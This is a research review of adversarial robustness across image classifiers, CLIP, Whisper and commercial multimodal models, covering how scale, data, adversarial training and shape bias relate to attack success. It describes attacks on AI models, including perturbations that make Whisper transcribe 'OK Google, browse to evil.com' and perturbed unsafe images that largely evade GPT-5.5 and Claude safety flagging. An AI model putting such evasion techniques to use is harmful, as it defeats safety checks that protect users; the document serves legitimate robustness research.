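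Larger models appear more robust under other attacks. Under FGSM, accuracy more than doubles with size, but the iterative attacks found a damaging perturbation for every image, so the gain only shows that a single step fails more often on larger models. Under the transfer attack, accuracy rises by almost 10 points, about as much as accuracy on unaltered images. The smallest and largest models both kept about 87 percent of their unaltered-image accuracy under this attack.

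The median smallest perturbation, in the last column, grew about two and a half times from the smallest model to the largest, an improvement that the zeros don't show. The budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is still more than 60 times the largest model's median. The median would have to grow by the same factor four or five more times before accuracy at that budget reached 50 percent. This is a crude extrapolation from rounded figures, but it shows how long steady improvement could go unnoticed at a fixed budget.

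Some of the growth in the median distance may also come from better ordinary accuracy. Images the model already gets wrong usually count as zero. If they do here, about 40 percent of the smallest model's distances are zero, and its median falls near the 16th percentile of the distances for images it gets right. For the largest model, which gets fewer images wrong, the median falls near the 29th percentile. The median would therefore have risen even if the correctly classified images had become no harder to attack.

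The split between natural and adversarial robustness is sharper in models trained on broader data. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 60.5 percent on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.1 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the median smallest perturbation needed to fool the CLIP model was a tenth as large (0.0002 compared with 0.0020). CLIP's smaller transformer, B/32, scored 69.3 percent on ImageNet-R, compared with 44.7 percent for its ImageNet-trained counterpart, but its median was 0.0008 compared with 0.0049.

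The tenfold figure probably overstates the effect of the data. CLIP's lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet reduces its median, its zero-shot classification may add to the difference, and the gap between the two ResNet-50s was only twofold under another attack in the same study. Still, none of these results is evidence that CLIP's training made it harder to fool. This difference is also hidden at 8/255, where DeepFool left the two ResNet-50s with accuracies of 0 and 0.1 percent, too close to zero to tell them apart.

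CLIP has another weakness that ImageNet models barely share. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category in several places on each photograph. CLIP's ResNet-50 gave that category 40 percent of the time and the larger ResNet-50x16 did so 50 percent of the time, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases for ImageNet-trained models. The perturbation is deliberate but plainly visible, not small. Wang and colleagues think CLIP has this weakness because it learned to respond to text in images as well as to objects.

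### Other models with ordinary training

Larger DINOv2 models also handle non-adversarial image changes better, but they still fail almost completely under adversarial attack. *Dithering Defense* tested three undefended versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, and all three had retrieval scores below 1.6 percent under every attack. Under the random distortions, masks and style changes used by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger DINOv2 models did better, and the largest had the lowest failure rate of all 36 models, at 10.3 percent. The speech recognition family Whisper shows a similar contrast between random and adversarial noise. However, the two DINOv2 studies used different tasks, and scores below 1.6 percent are too close to zero to reveal a small benefit of size.

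Studies that tested whether larger models better resist adversarial perturbations found a small or irregular benefit. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones of the same type, but the difference was sometimes marginal and did not appear in every type. Across types, size and robustness were hardly correlated. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested wider and narrower versions of one convolutional network, Inception v3. With ordinary training, a version of intermediate size was the most robust, but with adversarial training, robustness kept rising with size.

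More pretraining data had no consistent effect either. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* used AutoAttack under the ℓ∞ norm to compare models trained only on ImageNet with versions pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k. At a given perturbation budget, pretraining made the standard vision transformer more robust but made Swin, a transformer that processes the image at several scales, less robust. But both models improved on natural shifts, and the medium-sized Swin's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 46.6 to 59.1 percent.

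The training objective also affected adversarial robustness. Pretraining models to fill in hidden parts of images lowered it, especially against large perturbations, while training them to match different views of the same image raised it. Some of the most accurate models lost accuracy fastest as the allowed perturbation grew, which suggests that many images they classify correctly lie close to ones they misclassify.

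None of the image models these studies tested with gradient-based attacks has much more than 300 million parameters. ViT-22B, the largest model in the earlier tables, is missing because its developers published no adversarial test of it. The evidence that accuracy under attack stays flat as models grow is therefore strong for small and medium-sized models, but evidence for the largest sizes has to come from other kinds of system.

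### Multimodal models in 2026

Much larger models now take images as input alongside text. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. With full access to the model and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the perturbations, their attacks left it almost unable to describe images or answer questions about them. They found that the attacks worked mainly through the image encoder, so a larger language model would probably not help much.

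Outside researchers cannot compute gradients for commercial models, so they rely on transfer, computing perturbations on other models and testing them on these. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different, chosen image. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged that the description matched the chosen image's closely enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on average across ten commercial models. The rate was 77.2 percent for GPT-5.4, 81.6 for Claude 4.6 and 80.9 for Gemini 3.1.

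Attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. On six of the models, the average success rate was 47.7 percent at 8/255, 67.3 percent at 12/255 and 81.4 percent at 16/255. A budget of 16/255 lets every colour value change by up to about 6 percent of its full range, which may be visible on smooth surfaces.

The results also show that a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Nie and colleagues ran six earlier attacks on the same ten models at 16/255, and their average success rates ranged from 0.6 to 65.5 percent. Testing only the weakest attack would have made the models look almost immune. The 0.6 percent rate also suggests that the judge rarely counted an accidental match as a success.

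One of those earlier attacks comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, who had tested it on older models. Comparing the two studies shows how the same attack fared on successive releases:

| Company | Older model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 88.0% | GPT-5.4 | 43.5% |
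| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | Gemini 3.1 | 77.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | Claude 4.6 | 76.7% |

The studies may differ in images and settings, so small changes mean little. The large changes go in opposite directions, and success rates for two other attacks in both studies changed in the same directions. Newer models are therefore not consistently harder to fool with transferred perturbations. Claude's low rate in the older test may only reflect a difference between its image encoder and the models used to compute the perturbations. When Li and colleagues tried only to cause a wrong description of any kind, they succeeded in 66.7 percent of cases on Claude 3.5 and in more than 97 percent on each of the other three models they tested.

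Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 64 percent of the time without reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort. When they perturbed unsafe images, the share that GPT-5.5 flagged fell from 76.3 to 9.1 percent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged from 65.7 to 1.0 percent.

These rates show that scale has not removed the weakness, but they don't show whether it is shrinking. Finding out would require measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each model, which only the companies could do well.

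### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from near zero, and larger models then score higher. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* tested models with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy rose from 34.1 percent for ResNet-50 to 46.7 for ResNet-152, and from 55.6 percent for the smallest Swin to 62.3 for the largest. But accuracy rises slowly with compute. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, which would take a model from 70 to about 71.6 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent on the same dataset at 8/255, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic training images. They estimate that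 matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. They put human performance at about 90 percent, because around a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original category.

Broad pretraining does little to improve these returns unless the pretraining is itself adversarial. Adversarial training reached 57.3 percent accuracy at 4/255 with a Swin trained from scratch and 57.4 percent with one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Starting from CLIP's image encoder lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 49.7 to 42.8 percent. But Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder trained on adversarial examples throughout its pretraining on web images and captions, then trained the combined model in the usual way. Under strong attacks, its accuracy on questions about images was 11.7 points higher than that of LLaVA versions whose CLIP encoder received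 adversarial training only after pretraining.

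## A speech recognition family tested with random and adversarial noise

The effect of size is easier to see in speech recognition than in image models, whose accuracy under attack is near zero. Olivier and Raj tested all five sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recognition model, with loud random noise and with faint adversarial noise, and scored both the same way. Larger models made fewer errors under both. But at every size, the adversarial noise did about as much damage as random noise with a hundred times its amplitude.

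### Word error rate and decibels

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text. The recording is a list of numbers that trace the sound wave. Whisper uses 16,000 numbers per second, so ten seconds of speech contains slightly more numbers than a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The usual score is word error rate, which compares the model's transcript with the correct one:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the correct transcript

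Suppose someone says "please close the window" and the model writes "please close a window now". It has substituted one word and added another, so its word error rate is 2/4, or 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent, because a model can add any number of words.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the size of the speech x with the size of the noise δ, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

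At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, so white noise is a hiss about as loud as the speaker. Every further 20 dB makes the noise's amplitude ten times smaller, so at 40 dB it is a hundredth of the speech's. Olivier and Raj describe noise at 35 to 40 dB as nearly imperceptible.

### Five model sizes under both kinds of noise

Olivier and Raj took 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They added white noise at 0 dB, and separately used 200 steps of projected gradient descent to find adversarial noise for each recording and model. These are the word error rates of the multilingual versions of Whisper, in percent:

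| Model | Parameters | No added noise | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

From the smallest multilingual Whisper model to the largest, word error rate falls by about 65 percent under both white noise and the 40 dB attack. Worst-case performance therefore improves with size in this family, and the models that handle white noise better also handle attacks better.

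However, the gap between the two kinds of noise hardly changes from tiny to large, even though the number of parameters grows fortyfold. In every row, the attack at 40 dB does slightly more damage than white noise at 0 dB. If word error rate keeps changing beyond 40 dB at the pace shown in the last two columns, a fainter attack would do the same damage as the white noise at roughly 42 dB for tiny, 41 for base, 43 for small, and 41 for both medium and large.

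The results for the English-only versions of Whisper are less regular. The 40 dB attack did 17 points more damage than white noise to the base model and 8 points more to the small one, but slightly less to the tiny and medium ones. With only 75 recordings, about nine minutes of speech, differences of a few points mean little.

The improvement with size is probably visible in this test because word error rate is measured over many words per recording instead of a single label, and because the noise limit was low enough for the larger models to get most words right.

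The hundredfold ratio is a lower limit, because the attack at 40 dB did not find the most damaging noise. Olivier and Raj also ran an attack under the ℓ∞ norm, with a limit so tight that the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 49 dB. This noise had about a third of the amplitude of the 40 dB noise but did more damage to every model, with word error rates of 77.4 percent for small and 38.8 percent for large. White noise at 0 dB has nearly 300 times the amplitude of this noise.

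The gap also looks less constant under the ℓ∞ attack. Word error rate under the attack exceeded the white-noise result by 25 points for the small model, 13 for medium and 6 for large. The largest models may have begun to close the gap, or 200 attack steps may not get as close to the worst possible noise for a larger model. A stronger attack would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

### What broader training data changed

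The Whisper models learned from about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, with many speakers, languages and recording conditions. To see what this breadth contributed, Olivier and Raj ran the same tests on a transformer from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, which had trained only on LibriSpeech. Whisper small is the closest match in size and ordinary accuracy:

| Model | Parameters | No added noise | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
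|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |

Whisper small's word error rate was 37 points lower than SpeechBrain's under white noise, but the two models were practically level under attack. Whisper small is also about 50 percent larger, which should help it in both tests. Interpolating between Whisper base and Whisper small suggests that a Whisper model of SpeechBrain's size would have a word error rate of about 60 percent under white noise and 68 percent under the 40 dB attack. At equal size, then, the broader data helped greatly with random noise but apparently not at all with the attack.

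Broader data therefore widened the gap. By the same rough estimate, an attack on SpeechBrain at about 30 dB matches the effect of white noise at 0 dB, compared with 43 dB for Whisper small.

This comparison may understate the benefit of Whisper's data, because the test recordings came from the same collection as SpeechBrain's training data. The English-only Whisper small also still did 9 points better than SpeechBrain under the 40 dB attack, although it did 43 points better under white noise.

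It is well established that broad training data helps with ordinary recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, compared it with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech model. Both had a word error rate of 2.7 percent on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, but on 13 other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8 percent and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3. This gap between models with equal LibriSpeech scores is the speech equivalent of effective robustness. With added noise, many LibriSpeech-trained models beat Whisper at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, and Whisper pulled ahead only as the noise grew louder. The 0 dB test therefore favours Whisper.

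A later benchmark, *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), tested three versions of wav2vec 2.0 that have the same architecture and 317 million parameters each. The table shows how much each kind of noise raised word error rate on LibriSpeech. The white-noise figures are adjusted for how badly the noise degrades the sound, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Hours of training audio | White noise | Attack |
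|---|---|---|
| 960 | 28.2 | 44.3 |
| 60,000 | 17.1 | 58.0 |
| 63,000 | 15.1 | 61.0 |

With more training audio, the damage from white noise fell by almost half, but the damage from attacks grew. On recordings of TED talks, the attacks added 17.9 points for the first and third versions and 24.0 for the second, so more data did not protect against attacks there either. The versions also differ in training method, and the extra hours of audio added more than breadth. But these results agree with the SpeechBrain comparison that what helps with random noise need not help with an attack.

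Tolerance of random noise can still help defend against attacks. Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every recording before the model processes it, to partly mask the attacker's noise. On Whisper base, this cut word error rate under the 40 dB attack from 80.4 to 21.4 percent. It also raised word error rate on unattacked recordings from 3.4 to 9.6 percent, and an attack designed to account for the added noise might cause more errors.

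### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

The attacks described so far only had to cause errors. Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", a result random noise would almost never produce. They succeeded on 53 to 82 percent of the recordings with the multilingual Whisper models, and on every recording with SpeechBrain.

Attacks on larger multilingual models needed louder noise. The average signal-to-noise ratio of successful attacks fell from 36.6 dB for tiny to 26.6 dB for large, so the noise had roughly three times the amplitude relative to the speech. The English-only models showed no such trend and stayed between 39 and 41 dB. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make a model harder to steer. This finding is tentative because it rests on 17 recordings. The success rates are also uncertain because Olivier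 and Raj write that they counted only attacks above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest multilingual models are below that.

A much simpler attack, using 30 steps and noise at only 45 dB, made the multilingual medium model detect the wrong language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data, word error rate rose above 100 percent. For English and Italian it rose by 16 to 60 points, except when the attack targeted English and the speech was already in English.

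### Tests on more recordings and newer models

Shah and colleagues also tested Whisper across sizes, on LibriSpeech and on TED talks. Their attacks averaged over four noise levels from 10 to 40 dB, and their white noise over four levels from 0 to 30 dB. The figures show the increase in word error rate, with white noise again adjusted for sound quality:

| Whisper model | White noise, audiobooks | Attack, audiobooks | White noise, TED talks | Attack, TED talks |
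|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.0 | 96.7 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Small | 5.4 | 71.1 | 4.9 | 69.8 |
| Medium | 3.3 | 51.9 | 3.5 | 61.3 |
| Large | 3.5 | 43.6 | 2.6 | 63.6 |

Larger models again do better under both kinds of noise, but they improve more under random noise. On audiobooks, the damage from white noise falls by 68 percent from base to large, and the damage from attacks by 55 percent. On TED talks, the falls are 70 and 21 percent, and the large model does no better under attack than the medium one. The gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks therefore grows with size here instead of staying constant. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) also found that smaller Whisper models degrade more under random noise, in Javanese and Sundanese. Shah and colleagues found that the smaller Whisper models were more resistant to attacks that use one fixed piece of noise against every recording.

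Olivier and Raj gave the attacker full access to the model, but later work shows that attacks can succeed without it. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) made Whisper large-v3, a newer version, transcribe all ten target commands without access to the model's gradients, though the noise was considerably louder than Olivier and Raj's, averaging 23.5 dB. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a company fine-tunes a public speech model and keeps the result private. They computed noise on the public model, at 27 dB or fainter, and played it to the private versions. Average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 percent across three languages and four models, including Whisper-large-v3-turbo. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples, with some additions, reduced it to 27.8 percent.

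Olivier and Raj also added their noise directly to the digital recording. Sound that travels through a room picks up echoes and other distortions, which could spoil a carefully computed perturbation. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes a test that played adversarial noise from a laptop speaker while Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, processed speech. The noise disrupted the model much more than random noise of similar magnitude did. The test allowed much stronger noise than the Whisper tests, so it does not show that a nearly inaudible attack would still work after travelling through a room.

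The size of the gap between adversarial and ordinary noise depends on the model, the attack and the kind of ordinary noise. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) tested small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, WavLM. At 20 dB, its stronger attack raised word error rate by about 50 points, while random noise raised it by 1 point. At 40 dB, its attacks added only 1 to 4 points, compared with more than 30 for Whisper large. A second person talking was also far more disruptive than random noise. At 10 dB, the second voice did as much damage to WavLM as the stronger attack did at 20 dB, though the voice had about three times the amplitude of the attack.

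A weak attack probably explains part of the difference from Whisper. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' attack on the transcription loss of a wav2vec 2.0 model added about 8 points on average between 10 and 40 dB. Shah and colleagues' attack on the same loss and model added 54 points over the same range.

None of the 2026 studies repeats the full comparison across the sizes of a newer family, but *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows especially clearly how adversarial noise differs from random noise. It tests attacks on the components that turn sound into input for newer speech systems. HuBERT, an older speech model also used to compute the noise, had a word error rate of 192.8 percent under attack and 9.8 percent under random noise of the same energy. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the adversarial noise in time so that it no longer lined up with the speech,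 the word error rate was only 13.9 percent. The noise was harmful because it matched that particular recording, which fits the geometric explanation that an attack concentrates its energy in the directions that affect the model most. They report that the attack also transfers to recent systems, including Qwen3-ASR and GPT-4o-mini-transcribe.

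## Whether more human-like models are harder to fool

People ignore the small perturbations that fool image classifiers, but the evidence only partly supports the expectation that models that recognise objects more as people do will ignore them too. Most measures of human-likeness barely predict adversarial robustness. Shape bias predicts it better, but probably because adversarial training raises both. The evidence also only partly supports the reverse expectation, that models that resist these perturbations will be more human-like, because adversarial training makes models more like people in some ways and less like them in others.

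### Human-likeness as a predictor of robustness

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared human-likeness with robustness in 118 image models. They took the models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library that scores models on how closely they resemble biological vision. The benchmarks are of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioural benchmarks compare a model's answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images.

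They then attacked every model with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These are far below the usual 4/255, at which most of the models would have scored close to zero.

| Average score | Most variance in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

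The 7.1 percent for behaviour corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.27, and some of that correlation may come from ordinary accuracy. Models still classify many images correctly when the attack budget is tiny, so a better classifier tends to score higher whether or not it is harder to fool. That would explain why the behavioural and engineering links disappear as the budget grows. On many individual behavioural benchmarks, the correlation with robust accuracy was negative at the two larger budgets.

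A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did, and the best predictors all concern texture or shape. Some compare a model's responses to textures with those of the early visual areas V1 and V2. Others measure shape bias, which was higher in models that were harder to fool.

Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had found such models more robust than ordinary ones, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that gradient masking inflated those results.

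### Where the shape-bias correlation comes from

Of the 118 models, at least four are ResNet-50s whose names indicate adversarial training, and five more used AdvProp, which mixes adversarial examples into ordinary training. Hoak and colleagues do not report the correlations without these models, and a few extreme points can create a correlation by themselves.

Suppose 114 ordinary models have an average shape bias of 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and an average robust accuracy of 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the two measures are uncorrelated. Adding four adversarially trained models, each with a shape bias of 60 percent and a robust accuracy of 55 percent, raises the correlation across all 118 models to 0.37.

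In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on ImageNet alone. They analysed networks with and without adversarial training separately. Among those without it, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy under attack. The most robust networks had all trained on adversarial examples.

Hoak and colleagues' models also vary in architecture and training data, so the same may not hold for them. But adversarial training is the most likely source of their shape-bias correlation, and rerunning the analysis without the adversarially trained models would test this.

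### Two routes to shape bias

Shape bias and robustness are only loosely connected, as six of the 48 networks show. The attack used 40 steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
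| Images repainted in the style of paintings | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% | 20% |
| Modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| NoisyMix, which adds noise and mixes images | 32% | 77.1% | 50.7% | 66% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

The network trained on repainted images has the highest shape bias in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack, less than a third of the accuracy of the network with the lowest shape bias.

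Training on repainted images forces a network to learn shapes, but the network can still detect those shapes through faint, fine detail that an attacker can change. Adversarial training directly penalises sensitivity to small changes. Much of an object's texture is fine detail, so a network that learns to ignore such detail relies more on shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) supports this account, finding that adversarial training gives networks smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels.

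Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how much of its accuracy each network kept when a filter removed fine detail from the test images. The ordinary network kept 63 percent, and the network with the strongest adversarial training kept 78 percent. The network trained on repainted images kept only 56 percent, so it depended on fine detail even more than the ordinary network did, despite its preference for shape.

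The perturbation budget in these tests was only 0.5/255, and each attack step was four times that size, so an attack with smaller steps might have found more damaging perturbations. That could lower the scores of the modern recipe and NoisyMix in particular, but it could not raise the score of the network trained on repainted images.

High shape bias does not guarantee robustness to random distortions either. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that pretraining on edge maps, which show only outlines, raised shape bias without consistently improving accuracy on corrupted images.

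A high shape bias is evidence of adversarial robustness only if the training that produced it also made the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Large pretrained models such as ViT-22B developed a high shape bias without adversarial training, so that bias gives little reason to expect them to be hard to fool.

### Making models more human-like on purpose

Two training methods make models more human-like without using adversarial examples, and both also appear to make them more robust. These results suggest that the division is less sharp than it looks in those six networks.

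In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks in a way that imitated how human sight develops from birth to age 25. The pictures were blurred at first, with weak colour and contrast, and became clearer as training went on. On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, the version tuned most strongly towards shape had a shape bias of 90 percent, compared with 34 percent for ordinary training. They also report that their networks resisted adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones.

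Most of the shape bias came from limiting contrast. In a variant of the method that reached 85 percent shape bias with all three changes, limiting contrast alone gave 73 percent and blur alone gave 41. The contrast step removes image patterns weaker than a set threshold. Adversarial perturbations are also faint, so a network that has learned not to rely on faint patterns may be harder to fool. If so, this training works partly for the same reason as adversarial training, though less directly.

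Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. People had marked the parts of images that helped them recognise an object, such as an animal's face, and an added loss term pushed the network's gradient with respect to the image to match these maps. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took a perturbation with an average ℓ2 size of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that was much less accurate on ordinary images.

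Linsley and colleagues changed how human-like the networks were and then measured their robustness, which gives more direct evidence than a correlation. But their attack took only three gradient steps, and their training altered the gradients the attack follows, so gradient masking may account for part of the gain in robustness.

The same study found the opposite of the expected pattern among networks without this training. Across its 283 networks, the more accurate ones generally took larger perturbations to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations overlapped less with the parts of the image that people use (−0.53). Most networks either tolerated larger perturbations or were fooled by changes to the parts people use, but not both. The most accurate network, a large transformer, appeared to tolerate perturbations about as well as adversarially trained ResNet-50s. This would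 be strong evidence that scale helps if it held under AutoAttack, but the study's attack used three steps, which are too few to establish it.

### What adversarial training does to human-likeness

Conversely, one might expect a robust model to behave more like a person. In their 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues included five ResNet-50s trained with the same procedure but different ℓ2 budgets. The models' shape bias rose with every increase in the budget. The table gives their average accuracy on the 17 test sets and their error consistency with people (κ).

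| Training budget (ℓ2) | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0% | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Accuracy does not explain the rise in κ, because the most robust network's accuracy was further from people's 72 percent than that of the network with a budget of zero. However, a ResNet-50 from another source had a κ of 0.208 without adversarial training, so two ordinary networks with the same architecture can differ by about half the gain in the table.

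Adversarial training also made the networks worse at handling random degradations, and larger perturbation budgets made the effect stronger. Rotating images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50 percent. People can usually recognise a cat lying sideways, so the networks became less human-like in this respect as they became more robust to tiny changes.

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found similar trade-offs in other networks and with ℓ∞ training. These are their results for a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, alongside people's:

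| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape answers on conflicting images | 17.4% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 66.1% |
| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
| Rotation | 73.9% | 64.1% | 84.5% |

The average over all 17 sets fell only from 54.5 to 53.1 percent, because gains on some sets offset losses on others. The network moved closer to people on sets where outlines matter. On low-contrast images it went from better than people to much worse, perhaps because it had learned to ignore faint patterns even when they were all that remained of the object. Size made little difference among robust transformers. Increasing parameters from 26 to 104 million raised shape answers from 46.8 to 48.8 percent and lowered κ from 0.241 to 0.227.

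### Perturbations that change what people see

The best evidence that robust models share something with human perception comes from showing people the perturbations that fool those models. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations using ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Online participants saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

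Perturbations computed on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations from a robust network at an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance, which participants picked 60 percent of the time (chance was about 11 percent). Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same budget, had no such effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

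The robust network must therefore be sensitive to some of the same image changes as people. It was still easier to fool, since a perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people to the same degree.

The result also shows that although people ignore small perturbations computed on ordinary networks, they do not ignore all perturbations of the same size. However, an ℓ2 budget of 30 is large compared with most attacks. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes every colour value by about 20/255, five times the common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The experiment does not show that perturbations as faint as those that fool ordinary models can also fool people.

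### Images that divide robust models

If adversarial training gave models human-like categories, robust models should agree with people on images very unlike their training photographs, as well as on slightly altered photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that two robust classifiers label differently. They used four of the best robust classifiers: a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L (a newer convolutional network) and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L.

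Each image was designed for two classifiers with different target categories, such as lion for one and race car for the other. A search procedure adjusted the input to an image generator until each classifier gave its own target a high probability. There were three images for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and all ordered pairs of eight categories, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images by choosing between the two target categories, so ten people judged each image.

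Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. Guessing would give 50 percent. An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice at close to the chance rate.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers on an image made to divide them, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and average agreement across all four has to be about 50 percent. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched them at least 85.5 percent of the time. With real people, none of the four was clearly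 a better match than the others.

Classifiers that were not used to make an image are free of this constraint, and they matched people more often. The original four matched people on 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the images made with other pairs. Seventeen other robust models averaged 67.3 percent, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Among the seventeen, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack.

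All the classifiers in this experiment were robust, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training made them more human-like. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that adversarial training can have this effect. When a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed about handwritten digits or small photographs, people tended to agree with the robust model.

These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues because adversarial training only controls a model's answers within a small distance of its training images. It doesn't directly teach the model where the boundaries between categories should be further away, where many of the generated images lie.

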